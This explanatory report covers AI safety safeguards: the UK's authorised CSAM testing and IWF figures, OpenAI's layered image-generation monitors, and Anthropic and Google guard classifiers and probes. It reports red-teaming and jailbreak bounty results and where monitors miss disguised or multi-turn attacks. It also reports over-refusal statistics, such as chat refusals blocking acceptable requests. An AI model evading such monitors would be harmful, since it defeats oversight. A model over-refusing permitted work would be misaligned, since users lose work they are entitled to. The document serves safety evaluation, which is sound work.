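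Developers can also run proxy tests, which examine similar but legal behaviour. They might check whether a service that bans nudity can be made to produce explicit pictures of adults, or test the request filter with the generator switched off. If the service fails the adult test, its defences are weak in general. A pass is weaker evidence about CSAM, because developers often train and filter for child safety separately, and those safeguards could be stronger or weaker. A test with the generator off measures only the filter. The earlier rule of thumb, that no failures in n tests puts the true failure rate below about 3/n, gives no limit when there are no direct tests.

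Companies report what they find to the authorities. A report can help investigators find an offender or a child in danger. The number of reports depends on how many people use a service and how hard the company looks. Pfefferkorn predicted in 2024 that platforms would report all AI-generated CSAM, including images that are legal in the United States, and overload a system that already received more than 30 million reports a year.

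British rules also require some platforms to look for abuse imagery that people share. In November 2026 the regulator Ofcom extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. From February 2027, if Parliament approves, large platforms will also have to detect previously unseen CSAM in content that users share publicly, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. These checks may limit the spread of an image but do not stop a model from making it.

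### How much AI-generated material the IWF finds

When the British government announced the testing provision, it published IWF figures for the first ten months of 2024 and 2025:

| AI-generated CSAM, January to October | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports acted on (each a webpage) | 199 | 426 |
| Images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| Images and videos in the most severe category | 2,621 | 3,086 |
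| Images of children aged 0 to 2 | 5 | 92 |

The announcement led with the doubling of reports, but the number of individual images and videos fell by 14%. Each report covers one webpage, however many images it contains. The share in the most severe category rose from 41% to 56%, and 94% of the illegal AI images in 2025 showed girls.

*Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a government factsheet from May, reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. That was an increase of 26,385%, which implies that it found only 13 in 2024. The IWF classed 65% of the videos as the most severe category. Across 2024 and 2025, it assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos.

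These counts depend heavily on where analysts looked. In one investigation the IWF found 3,512 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month, equal to almost two thirds of its ten-month total for 2025. The totals also do not separate images made with commercial services from those made with models that offenders run themselves, so they cannot show how much abuse better testing of commercial services would prevent.

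### The dispute over authorised testing

The British government mainly argues that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. A direct test would let a developer measure the failure rate before and after a change. Authorised testers could also run proxy tests and direct tests on the same models to find out how well the proxy results predict the direct ones. That would help the many companies that never receive authorisation.

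The tests themselves would create illegal images, which could leak, distress the staff who see them or resemble real children. The planned safeguards are meant to reduce these risks, but nobody can judge them until the government publishes them. In its memorandum, the Home Office argues for keeping the power to create new offences partly because an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions. The maximum penalty for those offences would be a fine, but if the minister withdrew a tester's authorisation, the tester would also lose protection for any further tests.

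The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners think the measure does not go far enough. One response, quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, called for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". Under a voluntary scheme, the companies with the weakest safeguards can decline to test. Careful companies may also look worse if they publish their results, because more thorough testing tends to find more harmful outputs, as the industry body Tech Coalition points out in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*.

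A general duty would be hard to combine with a small group of approved testers, unless those testers examined other companies' models. Another part of the Act gives some companies a reason to test their safeguards, though it doesn't require them to. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of adults, but it is a defence to prove that you took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person shown. The Act's separate offence for CSAM generators gives ordinary developers no similar incentive, because the government intends it for people who adapt models specifically to make abuse images.

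Those adapted models are the hardest problem for authorised testing. Offenders take a freely available model, train it further on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and run it on their own computers, where no company's filters apply. AISI accepts that checks before release "cannot fully prevent misuse", particularly of models that anyone can download. Testing could still help developers decide whether to release such a model, since nobody can recall it afterwards. For models that offenders have already adapted, the government relies on the new CSAM generator offence, which carries up to five years in prison but had not come into force by late August 2026.

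## The checks around ChatGPT's image generator

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can add checks that users cannot remove, unlike a company that releases its model for download. OpenAI has published test results for the checks around ChatGPT's image generator at three releases: GPT-4o image generation in March 2025, Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September 2026. The company tested each release differently, so the results are more useful for understanding how the checks work than for judging whether the service has become safer.

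### The layers

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the checks at the first release. In ChatGPT, the chat model receives the request and decides whether to call the image generator. Post-training has taught it to refuse some requests, in which case the generator never runs. If the chat model calls the generator, text and image classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded image, and can block generation. A CSAM classifier and what OpenAI calls a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" then check the generated image before the user sees it.

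The monitor is a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a request or an output breaks a policy. It takes the written policy as input and reasons about how it applies, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only from labelled examples. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Because the policy is an input, the company can change a rule without retraining the model. It often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns how people use it. Safety reasoning uses a lot of computing, up to 16% of the total in some launches. Before the 2025 launch, OpenAI also used a reasoning model to find ambiguous passages in its own policies, according to *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025).

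The 2026 releases kept this basic design but gave the reasoning monitor more of the work:

| Stage | GPT-4o images (March 2025) | Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the generator receives the request | Chat model may refuse | Safety classifiers check the request | Language model checks the request against policy |
| Prompt and uploaded pictures | Text and image classifiers | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor, with prompt and picture judged together |
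| Finished picture | Reasoning monitor and CSAM classifier | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |

Judging the prompt and the uploaded picture together helps catch malicious edits. A holiday photograph and a short instruction about clothing may look harmless separately but together amount to a request for a nude image of a real person.

OpenAI reviews accounts after the user has received a picture or a refusal. With Images 2.0, it extended its existing reviews for biological misuse from text to images. Reasoning models with strong biological knowledge and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, and the models use the image monitor's findings as one signal. The company suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse and may notify the police in extreme cases, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). NTI's *Risky Business*, an outside assessment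 of the safeguards for text, adds that OpenAI watches social media for newly discovered weaknesses.

### What refusals cost in 2025

Before the 2025 launch, OpenAI hired outside red-teamers to attack the generator, turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, and ran it with and without refusals by the chat model. It did the same with program-written conversations and with text prompts meant to resemble real use. For each test, OpenAI reported one score that falls when the system produces a forbidden picture and another that falls when it refuses a request the policy allows.

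| Test | Checks in use | No unsafe output | No over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Prompt and output blocking | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Human red-teaming | Blocking plus chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Automated red-teaming | Prompt and output blocking | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Automated red-teaming | Blocking plus chat refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | Prompt and output blocking | 0.929 | 0.996 |
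| Realistic prompts | Blocking plus chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

Chat refusals reduced unsafe outcomes from 4.5% to 2.9% in the human red-teamers' conversations, but raised over-refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If both scores cover the same conversations, the system refused about five more acceptable requests for each unsafe picture it prevented. The effect was largest for violent, abusive and hateful images, where unsafe outcomes fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and over-refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. Red-teamers write many prompts close to the limits of the policy, where a cautious model is most likely to refuse something acceptable.

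On realistic prompts, chat refusals raised over-refusals only from 0.4% to 0.7% and lowered unsafe outcomes only from 7.1% to 6.8%. The unsafe rate was, oddly, higher than in the adversarial tests, and OpenAI does not explain why. The company took the realistic prompts from across its safety categories, so the rate probably applies to sensitive requests, not to all requests.

At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic photographs of children. A classifier sorted uploads into those showing a realistic child, a realistic adult or no realistic person. OpenAI tuned it to treat borderline cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic children but only 77.6% of the realistic adults.

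The company also reduced refusals by loosening its policy. Its older DALL·E generators were meant to block every picture of a public figure. The new rules allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, but kept limits on sexual, violent and hateful content. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. The earlier rules had blocked edits such as making a person heavier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. A looser policy also lowers the measured rate of unsafe images, even if the images stay the same, because fewer count as violations.

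### Why two layers catch more than one

For Images 2.0, OpenAI measured the layers separately. It had the model make 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce forbidden ones, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the policy. The company then worked out which of the 685 each layer would have blocked. OpenAI published the totals for each layer, the number that only the prompt layer caught and the number that both layers missed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

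| Violating images | Image layer caught | Image layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer caught | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt layer missed | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The image layer alone has a recall of 87.3%, and the prompt layer alone has 77.2%. Either layer can block an image, so a violating image reaches the user only if both miss it. Both missed 27 of the 685, or 3.9%, which makes the combined recall 96.1%. A second layer that can block on its own never lowers recall, but how much it helps depends on whether it misses the same images as the first. If the two layers' misses were independent, the combined recall would be:

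combined recall = 1 − (1 − image recall) × (1 − prompt recall)

With these figures the formula gives 97.1%, or about 20 missed images instead of the actual 27. The layers therefore miss the same images more often than the formula predicts. The prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer also caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed. It still stopped 60 of the 87 images that would otherwise have reached users. A prompt layer that recognised only images the image layer already caught would have added nothing, however high its recall.

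Wrongful blocks also add up across layers. If each layer blocks 1% of acceptable requests, the two together block between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Blocking a request only when a second check confirms the first reduces wrongful blocks.

OpenAI reports that 99.1% of the outputs in this test were safe. That figure counts both the 658 violating images that the layers caught and the 2,427 images that the grader considered acceptable. A filter that blocked everything would score 100% on this measure, and OpenAI does not report how many of the 2,427 acceptable images its checks would also have blocked.

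### Why thinking mode has lower recall

In the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which OpenAI trained to turn unsafe requests into safe pictures, the checks catch a smaller share of the violating images, but the final results are almost the same:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
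| Recall of the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The final unsafe rate is the share of images that violate the policy multiplied by the share of violating images that the checks miss. That is 22.0% × 3.9% in standard mode and 6.7% × 12.5% in thinking mode. The checks miss about three times as large a share in thinking mode, but only about a third as many images violate the policy, so the final rates are similar.

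Recall is most likely lower because thinking mode itself turns the most obvious violating requests into safe pictures. Both a filter and a reasoning model can easily recognise a prompt that openly asks for something forbidden. The remaining violations come from subtler prompts, which are harder to catch. The prompt layer's recall fell much further than the image layer's, which fits this explanation. Thinking mode may also add details that the user never typed, which a check on the prompt cannot detect.

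Recall alone would therefore make thinking mode look worse than it is. But thinking mode's training hardly changed what reached the user in this test. It prevented about 153 violating images per 1,000 prompts, and the checks would have stopped nearly all of them anyway. Users still benefit because they more often receive an acceptable picture instead of a refusal, and the service depends less on its filters. The difference between 0.87% and 0.84% could easily be due to chance, since the standard-mode figure is based on only 27 images and is uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points either way. OpenAI made more images in thinking mode because the first run produced too few violations to measure recall precisely.

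If someone sends 100 different prompts as difficult as those in the test, and each has a 0.87% chance of producing a forbidden image, the chance of getting at least one is about 58%. This is one reason to review accounts as well as single requests. In standard mode, the checks stopped about 24 violating images for each one they missed, so a persistent user would leave many blocked attempts for reviewers to find. In thinking mode, the checks stopped only seven for each miss, so reviewers would have fewer blocked attempts to find, but they could make up for this by also counting suspicious prompts that the model turned into safe pictures.

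### Results by category in Images 2.5

Images 2.5 comes in two versions, called Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI gave both of them, and Images 2.0, a common set of adversarial prompts and sorted each result into one of three outcomes: a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture shown to the user. OpenAI reported these shares:

| Category | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe shown | Flare: unsafe shown | Images 2.0: unsafe shown |
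|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
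| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Sunburst's overall rate of unsafe images shown was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but no difference in this outcome was statistically significant. The company used an exact McNemar test, which compares two models on the same prompts and counts only those where their outcomes differ. If the models are equally safe, each should do worse on about half of those prompts, as with coin tosses.

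Most categories have too few failures to show a difference this way. OpenAI does not say how many prompts each category has, but the extremism figures fit a set of 39, in which the 2.56% for Images 2.0 would be a single picture. The sexual-content rates fit one failure in 193 prompts for Sunburst and four for Images 2.0. If those five failures came from five different prompts, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 37.5% of the time.

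Sunburst and Flare produced safe pictures for 77.0% and 79.4% of all prompts, significantly more than Images 2.0 (75.2%), and the checks blocked correspondingly fewer. This is the clearest change, as it was with thinking mode.

Protection against sexual images depends almost entirely on the checks. Only 10.4% of prompts in that category led Sunburst to deliver a safe picture, but the checks blocked about 170 requests for each unsafe picture shown. In the wrongdoing category, they blocked fewer than four for each unsafe picture shown. Wrongdoing may be harder for the monitor to detect because a picture that helps someone commit a crime can look like an ordinary document or diagram.

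### Why the two 2026 tests give different rates

In April, OpenAI reported that 0.87% of Images 2.0's outputs in standard mode were unsafe and got past the checks. In September, it reported 1.64% for the same product. The two tests differed in several ways, so the higher figure does not show that Images 2.0 became less safe.

In April OpenAI generated every image first and then checked which ones its safeguards would have blocked. It counted an acceptable image as safe even if a safeguard would have blocked it. In September a blocked prompt produced no image and went into a separate category. OpenAI calls this category "unsafe generation blocked", but it includes every adversarial prompt that the safeguards stopped, and some of those might have led to acceptable images.

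That change would not by itself raise the share of unsafe images shown, so the prompts, the grading or the checks probably changed too. OpenAI does not say which mode of Images 2.0 it used for comparison, or whether the policy and the grader were the same as in April. The 1.64% can be compared with the scores of the two newer models in the September test, but not with the April result. The 2025 scores are not comparable either, because they came from different tests under different rules.

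Errors by the automated grader could affect all of these figures. For Images 2.0, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements, which reduces random mistakes but does not correct a mistake the grader makes every time. The grader and the monitor both apply OpenAI's policies, so they may also misjudge the same images. If 1% of the 2,427 images the grader labelled acceptable were actually unsafe, and the checks missed them too, the number of unsafe images reaching users would rise from 27 to 51. Neither of the 2026 system cards reports how often the grader agrees with human reviewers.

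Neither card gives an over-refusal rate, although OpenAI published one in 2025. The rate matters because a system can reduce unsafe images by refusing many more acceptable requests, as the 2025 scores show. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the safety system rejected API requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. The developer could not tell whether the generator was making bad pictures or the filter was too strict. One complaint is little evidence of how common the problem is, but OpenAI could show this by running acceptable requests through the same checks and publishing the share they block.

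### What outside testers found

Outside tests of political images gave much worse results than OpenAI's own. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (October 2026) that OpenAI's new generator made images spreading false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases. In OpenAI's September test, only 0.35% to 0.71% of political prompts led the new models to show an unsafe image.

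Both results could be accurate, because the testers used different prompts and different definitions of failure. NewsGuard looked for pictures that spread a false claim. OpenAI counted pictures that its grader judged to break the company's policy, so a misleading picture of a candidate counted as safe if the policy or the grader allowed it. But OpenAI says its rules prohibit convincing political deepfakes of real people. If NewsGuard's pictures fall under that rule, either OpenAI's test prompts left out a common way of requesting them or its grader missed the violations.

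Other companies' image generators have the same problem. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, repeated a set of election tests from the spring on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real safety improvements. In December, NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) that ChatGPT's latest generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders. Accurate text makes image generators useful for posters and diagrams, but it also makes such forgeries more convincing.

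### Biological safeguards for pictures

OpenAI also wrote a new safety policy because its image generator could produce accurate text and diagrams. When it launched GPT-4o image generation in 2025, it ran no tests for severe risks beyond those it had already run on GPT-4o itself. It did test Images 2.0 for these risks, and a bioweapons expert judged a few of the pictures accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances.

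OpenAI responded by treating the model as if it had reached the "High" level of biological capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. A model at that level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI wrote an image version of its existing policy for judging dangerous biological content in text, because labels, arrows and layout can carry information that a short caption would not reveal. The reasoning monitor applies the image policy and stops the job if any uploaded or generated picture violates it.

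An expert was needed because ordinary red-teamers may not recognise a dangerous answer. OpenAI says that most red-teamers lack the relevant biological knowledge, and that most biologists have little experience of getting around a model's safeguards. It therefore pairs red-teamers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests.

OpenAI tested the image monitor on 772 images in this risk category and found recall and precision comparable to those of its text safeguards, but it published neither figure. The set presumably included some harmless biological images, because if all 772 violated the policy, every flag would be correct and precision would mean little. Missed violations could matter more here than in most other categories. An OpenAI executive said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that biological safeguards needed "near perfection", with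 human monitoring to catch harmful uses that automated detection misses.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI also measured biological capability directly. It gave the image model questions designed for text models, told it to draw a picture containing its reasoning and final answer, and graded only the answer. It ran similar tests for cyberattacks, a risk it had dismissed for Images 2.0 because image models cannot run code. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High level in either area. These results are consistent with the expert's earlier finding, because a model that fails difficult written questions may still draw a diagram that helps a novice. OpenAI kept the stricter biological safeguards for both models.

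## Guard models that check every request

OpenAI's image monitor takes the written policy as input each time it checks an image. A developer can instead train a guard model on one policy, so that each check takes less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did this to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

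### From a written policy to a working filter

Anthropic calls the written policy a constitution. It lists kinds of content that the guard should block and similar kinds that it should allow. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the list of allowed content, the guard could learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

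A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes example requests and answers for every category. The developer asks for examples by category, so each one comes with a label. Software translates and rewords the examples to make the guard less dependent on particular phrases, and adds imitations of known attacks. Anthropic also included ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors instead of its users.

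Each guard is another language model, trained to predict the labels. The guard for answers estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, so the service can stop an answer partway. Live speech also requires this. Anthropic's researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, on multi-turn conversations from a public collection, the guards' false-positive rate could exceed the unguarded model's refusal rate by at most half a percentage point.

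To change the policy, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the guard. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At launch, the guards passed almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The update cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that such interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

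Updates can also increase false positives. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them while it adapted another set of Fable 5's guards to new threats. The developer has to measure recall again after each update, because a fall in interventions does not show whether the guard still catches dangerous requests.

### Why yes or no is too coarse

A user might upload a photograph of a badly injured hand and ask how to stop the bleeding. The picture is graphic, the request is reasonable, and the answer could be helpful or dangerous. With only one yes-or-no label for the whole conversation, the service could not determine whether to blur the picture, refuse the request or replace the answer. It also could not distinguish a borderline case from an obvious one.

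*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set that labels pictures, requests and answers separately, on a five-level scale from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. It has 1.5 million examples based on about 747,000 real and generated pictures. The label applies to a picture alone in roughly 229,000 examples, to a request about a picture in 529,000, and to an answer to such a request in 746,000.

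The levels for requests and answers come from the verdicts of three existing guard models, which often disagreed. One guard has three possible verdicts and the others have two each, giving 12 combinations. The researchers checked how often each combination corresponded to unsafe content in two labelled datasets, then grouped the combinations into five levels, which preserve disagreement that a majority vote would have hidden. The top and bottom levels require all three guards to agree.

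The researchers then trained guard models of three sizes on this data. Each model estimates the probability of every level, calculates the average level μ, and converts it to a score from 0 to 100:

risk score = 100 × (μ − 1) ÷ 4

A service can choose different thresholds for a children's app and a medical one without retraining the guard. On seven tests with pictures, the largest model had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 79.7%, 4.1 points above the best competing guard. On text alone it averaged 83.7%, 1.2 points above the best specialised text guard, although its training data contained no text-only examples. Of the training methods the researchers compared, replacing two labels with five gave the largest improvement.

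Part of the model's lead over other guards may come from tuning. The researchers set its threshold separately for tests that supplied validation data, which is impossible for a guard that returns only a fixed verdict.

On 5,000 examples kept out of training, the largest model chose the exact level 71.5% of the time and was within one level 96.6% of the time. But the levels for requests and answers mainly record how far three guard models agree, and a mild violation can be easy to agree on. When five people rated 600 examples, their most common choice matched the model's prediction 59.8% of the time, but matched the dataset labels it was trained on only 52.5% of the time. People agreed with the model's ranking of two examples 96.6% of the time when the scores were at least 50 points apart, but only 34.4% of the time when the gap was under 5, so a service should ignore small differences in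 score.

### Checking the request and the answer together

Anthropic's first classifiers checked requests and answers separately. Sharma and colleagues report results for two versions, and the one that people attacked was a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody submitted a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

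The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, and it cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Running Claude with it took 23.7% more computing power. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it used the broader policy on all four kinds of weapon. The low refusal rate therefore comes from a different system than the one Anthropic red-teamed for thousands of hours.

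Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak. Further testing found answers that a guard model could recognize as harmful only if it checked the request too. For example, "Yes, you can mix those" is fine advice about flour and sugar but dangerous advice about some cleaning products.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced separate guards for the request and the answer with one that judges the whole exchange. It first scores the request, then scores the request and answer together as the answer is generated. This took about 50% more compute than the separate guards because a larger model had to process every answer.

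### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most requests are plainly harmless, so a service can save money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and the service escalates a share e of its traffic, then:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

joint recall = recall of the first check × recall of the second check on what reaches it

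The service blocks a violation only when both checks flag it, so their recalls multiply. Either layer around ChatGPT's image generator, by contrast, can block on its own.

In this invented example, the first check uses 1% of the computing needed to generate an answer, and the second uses 50%. The second has 97% recall on whatever reaches it.

| Invented example | Traffic escalated | Average cost | Joint recall |
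|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on everything | 100% | 50% | 97% |
| First check with 98% recall | 5% | 1% + 5% × 50% = 3.5% | 98% × 97% = about 95% |
| First check with 99.5% recall | 10% | 1% + 10% × 50% = 6% | 99.5% × 97% = about 96.5% |

Checking requests in stages cuts the computing overhead from 50% to 3.5% but lowers recall by about two percentage points. Lowering the first check's threshold recovers most of that recall but adds 2.5 percentage points of overhead. Escalation only sends a request to a second check, so the first check can produce many more false positives than would be acceptable in a filter that refuses requests. If a wave of suspicious requests raised the escalation rate from 5% to 20%, the average overhead would rise from 3.5% to 11%.

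Cunningham and colleagues used a small language model to check all traffic and escalate about 10% of it to a larger one. The small model cost about a third as much per check, but it accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it ran on everything. The researchers therefore looked for a much cheaper first check.

They found one in probes, which are small classifiers that use the protected model's activations. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while processing each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

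probability of harm = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed x to write its answer, so the probe adds very little work. By the researchers' estimate for Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

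A probe that scores every token could stop an answer because of one odd word, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. They also gave most weight to the passages it scored as most harmful, to keep it from learning to flag the harmless opening of a conversation that turned harmful later.

In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a language model. The service then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the language model's at 45%. The probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

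The four designs compare as follows. A method counts as a serious breach if it drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | Serious breaches found | Red-teaming queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One check of the exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
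| Smaller language model, then larger | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row means 3.5% of the compute the old guards used, and it matches the invented example only by coincidence. Anthropic estimates that the final system would use about 1% as much compute as the protected model if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

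The saving is large enough that small differences in measurement hardly matter. The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the earlier figure came from a small sample and a different policy. Its rebuilt version of the separate checks refused 0.073% of real queries, so the drop from that system was about a third. The final design also refused more often than the two designs before it. Anthropic measured the final design's refusal rate in a month-long shadow deployment, in which the guard scored real traffic without blocking anything.

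The final system went through about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, which revealed one serious breach and no universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence that it is harder to break than the other designs. If it were as vulnerable as the separate checks, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 breaches on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three designs that check the exchange had eight breaches in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate checks. This is better evidence for judging the exchange as a whole, although the protected models differed and the researchers changed some questions and rewards during testing. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the design with two language models, using automated tools and considerable effort. The table does not count these.

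The software around the guard can also fail. During the first bounty, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the complete service because even a perfect classifier cannot help if the service does not act on its output.

### Probes and unfamiliar inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes work on inputs unlike their training data. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly using short prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a guard.

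| Errors | Simple averaging probe | Selected new probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Automatically disguised attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
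| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. A harmful request hardly affects the average in a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the probe missed almost all of these long attacks. Using the highest score of any token avoids this problem but can flag harmless prompts, because a very long one is likely to contain a few tokens with high scores. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which worked well on both long attacks and ordinary long prompts.

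This design helped much less with other changes in the input. The selected probe missed about three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. It also missed over 40% of the disguised attacks. Its overall error was still only 2.6%, close to Flash's 2.0%, but this is a weighted average in which the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable when attacks are rare, but the average is a poor measure of how the probe performs against a determined attacker.

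Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The service uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends uncertain cases to Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes of this kind in its Gemini products.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. But Kramár and colleagues at Google write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence. The two projects are hard to compare directly, because Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer and covers both the request and the answer, while Google's uses one layer and covers only the request. Cyberattacks are also a harder subject, because legitimate security work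 involves many of the same questions.

### Checks inside an image generator

An image generator also computes useful information before it finishes a picture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, describe a system from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses this information in three ways:

- A small classifier grades the prompt using the numbers that the generator's own text encoder has produced from it. The service blocks the worst prompts at this point.
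- For prompts of intermediate risk, the system changes those numbers. It identifies the words most closely related to a forbidden concept and reduces the part of their representation that matches the concept, so that the generator may produce a safe picture instead.
- Partway through generation, another classifier checks an estimate of the finished picture and stops the process if the estimate looks unsafe.

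The estimate is possible because these generators predict, at each step, the direction from noise to the finished picture. If t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, then:

estimated picture = current state + (1 − t) × predicted direction

The generator has already calculated the direction, so only the classifier adds noticeable work.

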